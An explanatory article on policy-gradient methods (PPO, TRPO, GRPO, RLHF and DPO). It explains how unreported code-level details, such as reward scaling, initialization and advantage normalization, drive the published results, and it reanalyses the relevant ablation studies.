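# How implementation details shape results in PPO, RLHF and preference optimization

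## PPO, RLHF and DPO, and what counts as a code-level detail

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the actions behind good scores more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is one of the standard algorithms for this. OpenAI researchers published it in 2017 after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. Language model developers later adopted it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons without reinforcement learning.

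Papers report results under the names PPO, RLHF and DPO, but the code behind those results also includes choices the papers barely mention, such as whether to rescale the rewards or how to set a network's starting weights. Some of these choices affect results as much as the choice of algorithm does. Understanding why requires some knowledge of what the algorithms themselves specify.

### The policy gradient and the advantage

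A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is a probability distribution over actions $a$ given the current state $s$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Policy gradient methods run the policy, collect a batch of states, actions and rewards, and then move the weights in the direction

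$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The symbol $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the batch. The gradient term is the change in the weights that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$, and $\hat A_t$ scales that change and sets its sign.

The total reward of the episode could serve as $\hat A_t$, and on average it would give the right gradient. It is very noisy, though, because each action takes credit or blame for everything that happened before and after it, and the noise grows with the length of the episode. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list six possible weights and favour the advantage, which brings the noise almost as low as it can go. The advantage rests on two other quantities. The value function $V(s)$ is the total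 reward the policy can expect from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation if the policy takes action $a$ first. Then

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

An action has a positive advantage when it is better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, so the gradient makes such actions more likely and the rest less likely.

Nobody knows the true advantage, so practitioners train a second network, the critic, to approximate $V$, and estimate the advantage from its predictions. The building block is the one-step surprise

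$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at its end and nothing before, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 in the states where the policy chooses the three tokens. With $\gamma = 1$, the temporal-difference errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token's advantage is 0.1, which is the first error alone. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.5, which is the final reward minus the critic's first prediction. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common value, it is about 0.47.

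So the size of the push on that token varies fivefold with $\lambda$ alone. A low $\lambda$ gives a low-variance estimate that is biased by the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$ an inaccurate critic adds no bias, but the estimate includes the noise of every later reward. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient however accurate the critic is.

### PPO and TRPO

Collecting a batch takes far more resources than a gradient step, so it is efficient to take many steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this with the plain policy gradient often leads to destructively large updates. The advantages describe the policy that collected the data, so they become unreliable as the weights change.

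PPO removes the incentive to move far. It tracks the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch, and maximizes

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

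With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective increases until the action is 1.2 times as likely as before, then stays flat. With a negative advantage, it stops increasing once the ratio drops below 0.8. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the gradient when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if an action with a positive advantage has a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of each update, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping.

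PPO repeatedly runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps in several parallel copies of the environment, computes the advantages, trains on the data for several passes in small batches, then discards the data. The critic learns by minimizing the squared error $(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2$ between its value estimate and a target. An optional entropy bonus rewards randomness in the policy to encourage exploration.

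The experiments in the PPO paper show how much a single setting can matter. Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit, the average score was −0.39. Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82. They also tried a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and its best versions scored 0.74 with a coefficient that adapts during training and 0.72 with a fixed one. Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.3$ scored 0.70, lower than both. The ranking also depended on the measure. On 49 Atari games, PPO came first on 30 by average reward over the whole of training. By reward over the last 100 episodes, it came first on 19, while ACER, an earlier method that reuses old experience, came first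 on 28.

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, limits the change in the policy directly. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, maximize the same average of ratio times advantage, without the clip, subject to

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right] \le \delta,$$

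with $\delta = 0.01$ in their robot experiments. Their theory calls for a penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state, with a coefficient of $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest advantage. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that multiplier is 39,600, and the steps become uselessly small. They therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit and the maximum with an average. Each update then requires an iterative solver, the conjugate gradient method, to find a direction, followed by a line search to settle the length of the step. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual account of the relation between the two: the paper treats PPO's clip as an approximation to TRPO's constraint that avoids the second-order computation.

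### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF first has to learn how to score answers, because an Atari game has a built-in score but there is no formula for scoring an answer to a request for advice. The standard pipeline has three stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a model that already predicts text and train it on example prompts paired with good responses, which raises the probability of those responses.

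In the second stage they sample pairs of responses from the SFT model and ask people which of the two is better. A reward model, usually the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to assign higher scores to the preferred responses. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

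A score gap of 1 predicts that people will choose the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\phi$ the reward model's weights. The loss depends only on the gap. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so the preference data do not say where zero is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that earlier work shifted the rewards to average zero. Any program that passes these scores on to PPO has to settle the matter somehow, if only by leaving the scores alone.

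In the third stage the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and trains on

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model with its weights frozen, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained only on text of the kind the SFT model writes, so its scores become unreliable far from that text. The penalty also helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard approach subtracts the penalty from the reward, so that PPO maximizes $r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*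 (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which PPO computes the ratio, the advantage and the clip separately for each token and then averages over the response.

RLHF with PPO therefore restrains the policy in two ways. The clip acts on the change within one update, while the penalty acts on the total distance from a fixed reference model. The two are easy to confuse because the PPO paper also uses $\beta$, but for a KL penalty between successive policies.

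Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, scores each of them, and gives every token in response $j$ the advantage

$$\hat A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 using GRPO, with rewards that came from checking whether an answer was correct, which also removes the need for a learned reward model.

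### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the RLHF objective and solves it on paper. For a given prompt, the objective for any policy $\pi$ rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

with

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy is the reference model reweighted toward responses with high reward, and the reweighting is sharper when $\beta$ is small.

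This formula is no use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, and writing the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, yields the DPO loss:

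$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\right)\right],$$

where

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right).$$

The policy now also serves as the reward model, with $\hat r$ as its implicit reward. Training needs the preference pairs and two sets of log-probabilities, but no sampling or critic. Each gradient step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, weighting the pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. If training begins at the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight falls to 0.12 when the implicit reward of $y_w$ is higher by 2, and rises to 0.88 when that of $y_l$ is higher by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

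The last substitution replaces $\pi^*$, which its formula ties to the reference model, with an arbitrary $\pi_\theta$, which has no such tie. In a small example that Zeng and colleagues reproduce, a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third zero, and the only preference in the data is for the first over the second. RLHF puts all the probability on the first response, since the third can never rise above zero. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero and the first has a nonzero probability, so the rest can go to the third, which does not appear in the preference data. DPO and RLHF can therefore reach different policies from the same starting objective, even before any differences in code. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO, but later work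 that Zeng and colleagues cite found that PPO did better.

### What separates a detail from a bug or a setting

A code-level detail is a choice that changes how the training algorithm behaves but appears only in the code, or in passing in the paper. The idea comes from *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), in which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues identified nine such choices in OpenAI's standard PPO program and called them code-level optimizations. One example is the critic's loss. The PPO paper gives it as a plain squared error. OpenAI's code also computes the error with the critic's new prediction held close to its previous one, and uses the larger of the two errors. Both forms now appear in the literature as PPO. For example, *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the critic's loss as either one.

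A bug differs from a code-level detail because the code fails to do what its author intended. For example, an appendix to the DPO paper prints the loss with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, although the main text has them the right way round. A programmer who copied the appendix would train a model to write the answers people rejected, and would fix the mistake on finding it. The clipped critic loss is a code-level detail rather than a bug because someone added it on purpose.

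A hyperparameter is a number that the paper reports and that readers can copy to reproduce the work, such as $\epsilon = 0.2$ or the ten passes over each batch in the PPO robot experiments. Switching frameworks, for instance from PyTorch to TensorFlow (two software libraries for neural networks), is meant to leave the calculation unchanged. Engstrom and colleagues therefore don't count it as a code-level optimization, which alters the algorithm's operation intentionally.

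Which of these categories a choice falls into depends on what the paper discloses. The PPO paper states that the learning rate falls steadily to zero over training on Atari, so that schedule is a hyperparameter. The same schedule is a code-level detail when a program uses it but its paper doesn't mention it. Similarly, dividing advantages by their standard deviation is a published step of GRPO but a code-level detail in PPO programs, because the PPO paper never mentions it.

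The name "PPO" was ambiguous from the start. The 2017 paper defines two versions, one with a clipped objective and one with a KL penalty whose coefficient doubles when the KL divergence is too far above its target and halves when it is too far below. That same year, Heess and colleagues used the penalty version to teach simulated robots to walk, while the experiments that established PPO's reputation used the clipped version. Published descriptions show this difference, but two groups that both use the clipped version may unknowingly use different critic losses.

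When method A beats method B, the cause may be the algorithm, the code around it, or more careful tuning of A. Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to the code. The causes are harder to separate in language models, as the baselines in the DPO paper show. For one task, Rafailov and colleagues ran two versions of PPO, one unchanged from a public library and one with normalized rewards and further hyperparameter tuning. Reward normalization is a code-level detail and the extra tuning is not, but the second version changed both, so a difference in score between the two versions cannot be credited to either change alone.

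## The experiment that separated PPO from its code

PPO's reputation rests partly on having beaten TRPO, but the size of that win depends on which TRPO code is used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) compared three public implementations of TRPO: the original 2015 code, a version from the research library rllab, and the version in OpenAI's baselines library, which the PPO paper had used for its comparison. All three were trained with the same settings on two tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged machine learns to run, and in Hopper, a single leg learns to hop forward without falling. The table gives the average final reward over five random seeds, with its standard error, and adds OpenAI's PPO.

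| Program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, OpenAI baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |
| PPO, OpenAI baselines | 2201 ± 323 | 2790 ± 62 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO outscores OpenAI's own TRPO by about 2,000 points but the original TRPO code by only 262, which is less than the standard error of PPO's score. On Hopper, the TRPO programs rank differently, and OpenAI's version scores slightly higher than PPO. Five seeds is a small sample. When Henderson and colleagues ran one TRPO configuration ten times on HalfCheetah and split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). But the HalfCheetah gap between the original TRPO code's 1939 and OpenAI's 205 is about six standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

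Henderson and colleagues compared whole programs, so they could show that the code affected results but not which parts of it were responsible. Engstrom and colleagues designed their 2020 experiment to identify those parts.

### Nine details and four algorithms

These are the nine choices that Engstrom and colleagues found in OpenAI's PPO code and that the matching TRPO code lacks:

1. The critic's loss has a clip of its own.
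2. The program divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread.
3. The networks' weights start as orthogonal matrices, with a scale that differs from layer to layer, instead of the library's default random values.
4. On some tasks the learning rate falls during training.
5. The program cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
6. It shifts and rescales observations, the numbers that describe the robot's state, to mean 0 and variance 1.
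7. It then cuts off observations outside a fixed range, usually −10 to 10.
8. Both networks use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as the nonlinear step between layers.
9. The program shrinks the combined gradient of both networks whenever its length exceeds 0.5.

None of these depends on PPO's clipped objective, so a programmer can add them to TRPO with little or no adaptation.

Testing every combination of nine on-off choices would take 512 configurations. Engstrom and colleagues had the computing power to test only the first four choices, which took 16. They trained PPO in each configuration on two tasks, Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and Humanoid (a human-shaped robot in three dimensions), with five seeds at each of several learning rates. They kept only the best learning rate for each configuration, because a detail can look harmful when the learning rate does not suit it. For each detail,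 they then compared the runs that used it with the runs that did not. Reward scaling, the falling learning rate and the initial weights each changed the rewards substantially, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores. They found no evidence that clipping the critic's loss helped.

The main experiment tests PPO and TRPO with and without the implementation details in OpenAI's PPO code. PPO is the standard version with those details, while PPO-M, for "minimal", keeps the clipped objective but drops them. TRPO is the plain algorithm, and TRPO+ adds PPO's details, along with a schedule for the KL limit as a counterpart to the falling learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The table shows the average rewards with 95% confidence intervals.

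| Algorithm | Code-level details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO-M | no | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO+ | yes | 3050 [2976, 3126] | 2466 [2381, 2549] | 1030 [979, 1083] |
| TRPO | no | 2791 [2709, 2873] | 2043 [1948, 2136] | 586 [576, 596] |

Two numbers summarize each task. The average algorithmic improvement (AAI) measures the effect of switching algorithm while keeping the code the same, and the average code-level improvement (ACLI) measures the effect of adding the details while keeping the algorithm the same:

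$$\text{AAI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{TRPO+}|,\ |\text{PPO-M} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

$$\text{ACLI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{PPO-M}|,\ |\text{TRPO+} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

On Walker2d, switching between PPO and TRPO changes the reward by 3292 − 3050 = 242 with the details and 2791 − 2735 = 56 without them. The AAI is the larger difference, 242. Adding the details raises the reward by 3292 − 2735 = 557 for PPO and 3050 − 2791 = 259 for TRPO, so the ACLI is 557. The published AAI and ACLI are 224 and 444 for Humanoid, and 99 and 421 for Hopper, although the table's entries give an ACLI of 423 for Hopper. By this measure, the details mattered more than the choice of algorithm on all three tasks.

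Despite their names, both metrics take the larger of two differences and ignore the sign. Averaging the signed differences is a fairer summary, and it makes the code details look even more important relative to the algorithm. By that measure, the code details add 408 points on Walker2d, 397 on Hopper and 288 on Humanoid. Switching from TRPO to PPO adds 93 points on Walker2d and 73 on Hopper but loses 68 on Humanoid.

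### Humanoid and the uneven search

The result on Humanoid is less clear-cut than it appears from the metrics. Adding the details to PPO-M gained 132 points, but replacing PPO with TRPO+ gained 224, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than the code-level details for someone starting from PPO. The value of the details also depended on the algorithm. They improved TRPO by 76% and PPO by 20%, and the ACLI of 444 comes entirely from the TRPO gain.

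Engstrom and colleagues also concluded that, with the code held fixed, the choice of algorithm did not seem to affect reward significantly on any task. Their intervals don't support this, because they don't overlap in three of the six like-for-like comparisons: PPO beats TRPO+ on Walker2d, TRPO+ beats PPO on Humanoid, and PPO-M beats TRPO on Humanoid.

The four algorithms also received different amounts of tuning. Engstrom and colleagues took PPO's details unchanged from OpenAI's code, then searched over the critic's learning rate, the clipping range and the learning-rate schedule. For TRPO+ they also searched over configurations of the details. TRPO+ may have won on Humanoid because of this search, and PPO might have caught up if its details had been tuned the same way. The search also inflates the apparent benefit of adding the details to TRPO, since plain TRPO had none to tune.

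Leaving TRPO+ out removes the problem. Plain TRPO and PPO-M both lack the implementation details, and PPO-M scores 56 points lower than TRPO on Walker2d, 99 higher on Hopper and 88 higher on Humanoid. Adding the details to PPO-M, which gives PPO, raises the scores by 557, 371 and 132 points. The details therefore account for most of PPO's lead over TRPO on all three tasks, though on Humanoid they account for only 132 of the 220 points. These results support the claim that PPO's lead came mostly from the details, but they contradict the broader claim that algorithms matter little.

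The experiment was also narrow. Every policy and critic had two hidden layers of 64 units, and every task was to teach a simulated robot to move from scratch. Some of the nine details have no obvious counterpart in RLHF. For example, tokens need no rescaling, and the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, so its initial weights are already set. The scores are evidence that unreported code can account for a published improvement, but they do not predict which details matter for language models.

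### Why the clip does not hold the policy in place

Engstrom and colleagues also studied whether PPO's clip, as intended, keeps each new policy inside a trust region, meaning close enough to the old policy that data collected with the old one is still reliable.

The clip has no effect on the first gradient step of an update. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, and nothing in the objective stops it from carrying some ratios past $1+\epsilon$. If a ratio overshoots, the gradient for that action becomes zero, which does not pull the ratio back. Because all actions share the same weights, gradients from other actions in the batch can move it even further.

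The measurements on Humanoid fit this account. The largest ratio in the batch was consistently above $1+\epsilon$ for both PPO and PPO-M, though one outlier among 2,048 state-action pairs is enough to exceed that bound. The average KL divergence stayed within the limit of 0.07 that TRPO used on the task for both versions. It rose throughout training with PPO-M, but peaked about halfway and then fell with PPO. Both versions optimize the same clipped objective, so the difference must come from the implementation details and the settings tuned alongside them. A falling learning rate would produce such a decline, although Engstrom and colleagues did not test that explanation separately.

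Henderson and colleagues had already found a larger failure when they replaced PPO's policy network, which had two 64-unit layers, with one that had layers of 400 and 300 units, and kept the other settings. The clip did not keep the larger network's updates small, and the KL divergence of each update was on average about 34 times larger. PPO's reward fell from 2201 to −1180 on HalfCheetah and from 2790 to 61 on Hopper.

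Engstrom and colleagues then removed the clip. Their PPO-NoClip sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{32}$, so the clip never takes effect, and keeps a configuration of code-level details chosen by search. It averaged 2867 [2701, 3024] on Walker2d, 2371 [2316, 2424] on Hopper and 831 [798, 869] on Humanoid. All three averages are higher than those of PPO-M, which has the clip but not the details, although the intervals overlap on Walker2d. PPO-NoClip was clearly worse than full PPO on Walker2d and roughly level with it on the other two tasks.

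This seems to contradict the PPO paper, in which the objective did far worse without a limit than with the clip. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Engstrom and colleagues' search gave PPO-NoClip policy learning rates between 5 and 7.5 times smaller than PPO's. Small steps keep the policy close to the old one, so a low learning rate can partly replace the clip. Their result shows that a well-tuned program can do without the clip on these tasks, but not that removing the clip from an existing program is harmless.

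### Surveys of PPO's other choices

A four-way ablation leaves out most of the choices in a PPO program. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built a single program with more than 50 switchable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They first set every choice to match OpenAI's code and checked that the program performed about as well as the PPO paper reported.

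Sampling all the choices at random produced agents that barely learned, because a single bad setting can ruin a run. Varying one choice at a time would also have been misleading, because many choices interact. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture or normalization, and varied one group at a time, along with the learning rate, around a configuration that already worked. They trained each configuration with three seeds and used the median score. They judged each choice by the 95th percentile score of the configurations that used it, which is roughly what a researcher could expect from trying 20 random configurations and keeping the best.

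The most surprising result was that making the initial weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. With these smaller weights, the robot's first actions cluster around zero whatever it observes. Rescaling observations was crucial on every task but Hopper. Separate networks for the policy and the critic did better than a shared one on four of the five tasks. Clipping the critic's loss lowered performance at every threshold tested.

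Their comparison of policy losses is the best evidence from this period that the algorithm matters too. They ran PPO's clipped loss against five alternatives in the same code, including the plain policy gradient, and swept the learning rate and each loss's own settings. PPO was best on four tasks and among the best on HalfCheetah. They did not test TRPO, so this result does not affect Engstrom and colleagues' comparison. The plain policy gradient scored poorly, but this is consistent with the success of PPO-NoClip. PPO-NoClip keeps the probability ratio, which corrects for the policy having changed since it collected the data, while the plain gradient has no such correction.

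Even the careful study by Andrychowicz and colleagues altered PPO, setting the clip's lower limit to $1/(1+\epsilon)$ instead of $1-\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the value they recommend starting with, the lower limit is 0.8 instead of 0.75. They also found that tanh was the best activation function and ReLU, a simpler function that sets negative inputs to zero, was the worst, whereas Henderson and colleagues had found that ReLU or a close variant usually performed best. The two groups used different code and different settings for everything else, so each recommendation may be right for its own program.

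The most detailed inventory is *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide to rebuilding OpenAI's program from scratch. It lists 13 core details, 9 for Atari games, 9 for robot control, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions made up of several discrete choices. Only three of the core details come from the theory of the algorithm: the clipped objective, generalized advantage estimation and the entropy bonus. Nine are choices made in the code, and the last is a set of diagnostic measurements.

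Engstrom and colleagues' list of nine details omits several of the 37. One is epsilon, a constant in Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight updates. OpenAI's code hardcodes it at $10^{-5}$, and the PPO paper never mentions it. Engstrom and colleagues used $10^{-8}$, the default in PyTorch. Their published settings also give PPO a gradient clipping value of −1, which appears to turn clipping off, although it is one of their nine details. The version of PPO in their ablation is therefore not quite OpenAI's. The Adam constant probably made little difference, since Andrychowicz and colleagues saw no effect when they varied it. Engstrom and colleagues' PPO also scored close to OpenAI's published results, with 3292 against 3424 on Walker2d and 2513 against 2316 on Hopper.

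OpenAI also changed its code, which it released in July 2017, rewrote that November and last updated in January 2020. The ICLR Blog Track guide lists three scores for OpenAI's PPO on the Atari game Breakout: 274.8 in the original paper, 114.26 in the library's October 2018 benchmark, and 409.3 in the guide's own runs of the final version. The scores come from separate experiments, so test conditions may explain some of the spread. Engstrom et al. and Andrychowicz et al. both worked from the final version rather than the code used for the 2017 paper.

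Some details in that final version look like mistakes. When an episode reaches its time limit, the program treats it as if it had ended and ignores the rewards that would have followed. The guide's writers thought this was wrong but copied it to match OpenAI's results. Handling the limit properly made no difference in Andrychowicz and colleagues' tests, where episodes could run for 1,000 steps. Other details look trivial but are essential. The program divides Atari pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, by 255 before passing them to the network. The guide's writers found that without this division, the KL divergence exploded on the first update.

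### Are programs with the same name interchangeable?

Most researchers download a PPO implementation rather than write their own, often from a different library than the one behind the result they are comparing against. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, identified 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as equivalent. They tested this assumption on PPO by running five popular implementations five times on each of 56 Atari games, 1,400 runs in all, with settings matched to the original publication as closely as they could.

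Three programs, OpenAI's baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, beat a professional human tester in half of their runs. The other two, RLlib and Tianshou, did so in less than 15%. Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their repository. The library seems able to score higher, since its documentation reports about 400 points on Breakout, about the same as the better programs. But a researcher who followed the example would have reported a weak baseline as PPO. The cause of RLlib's low scores remains unknown, and Hundal and colleagues accept that they may have misconfigured it.

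The three strong programs did not differ significantly across all 56 games taken together, but they did on nine individual games. Testing 56 games at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false positives, so some of the nine differences may be due to chance. The gaps on Atlantis, Double Dunk and Chopper Command are far too large to be due to chance, with p-values below one in a hundred million. On Atlantis, OpenAI's program averaged about 2.09 million points, against 0.88 million for Stable Baselines3 and 0.95 million for CleanRL.

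Much of the Atlantis gap came from outside the algorithm. OpenAI's program used a library that let episodes run past 108,000 frames, where the other two programs stopped. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit everywhere, OpenAI's average on Atlantis fell to about 0.85 million, and the differences on Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis disappeared, but results on six other games still differed. The programs also clipped and averaged gradients differently, but switching off either feature did not remove the discrepancies. Developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later suggested that the rest might come from differences in how the programs handle time limits and whether they clip the critic's loss.

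Hundal and colleagues also tested whether switching implementations can change a paper's conclusions. They repeated three experiments from a 2017 paper on the best settings for DDPG, another algorithm for robot control, using Stable Baselines3's version of DDPG. The original paper had recommended a particular network size, reward scale and batch size. Only the recommended batch size still performed best. The recommended network size tied with a smaller one, and the recommended reward scale tied with both alternatives. Both results went from a clear winner to a tie, though Hundal and colleagues describe them as flipped. They ran five agents per setting on one task, HalfCheetah.

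## Rescaling and clipping advantages, rewards and values

A PPO update uses rewards, the critic's value estimates, and advantages computed from both. Most PPO programs rescale or clip all three, and the order of the steps matters. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) retraces the steps in OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code. That program samples responses, scores them with the reward model and subtracts a KL penalty at each token. It then rescales the rewards, computes the advantages and rescales those too. The policy's loss uses the rescaled advantages, and the critic's loss is clipped separately. Changing the rewards therefore also changes the advantages, the critic's targets and the effect of every fixed threshold later in the loop.

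### Advantage normalization

Advantage normalization replaces each advantage $\hat A_i$ with

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\hat A_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 10^{-8}}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the advantages in the batch. The tiny constant prevents division by zero.

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the program has no baseline, so the rewards themselves serve as advantages. The three failures have a weight of zero and contribute nothing to the gradient. Normalization subtracts the mean of 2.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 4.33, which gives each failure an advantage of −0.58 and the success 1.73. The update then also pushes down the probability of each failure, with a weight one third as large as the success's.

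Subtracting the mean is nearly harmless if all four responses answer the same prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare it with a leave-one-out baseline $b_i$, which is the average reward of the other responses in the group. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_i$,

$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

In the example, the other responses average 3.33 for each failure and 0 for the success, so the leave-one-out advantages are −3.33 and 10. Multiplying these by three quarters gives −2.5 and 7.5, the same as subtracting the mean. Subtracting $b_i$ leaves the gradient correct on average because $b_i$ does not depend on response $i$, and changing the learning rate can compensate for the constant factor.

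If the four responses answer different prompts, the batch mean is a cruder baseline. Normalization then penalizes a failure on a question the policy almost never gets right as much as a failure on an easy question, even though the first is expected. A critic corrects for this by predicting a different value for each prompt. An accurate critic also keeps the average advantage close to zero, so subtracting the mean has little effect.

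Dividing advantages by their standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. A reward model whose scores are 1,000 times larger produces the same normalized advantages, so the same learning rate can work for both. But the division also removes the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 normalize to −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, although a gap of 0.01 may be only noise in the reward model. *Muesli* (2021), which describes a game-playing algorithm with a similar normalization, notes that the normalized advantages stay large even when the policy is close to optimal. Muesli therefore relies on a decreasing learning rate for training to settle.

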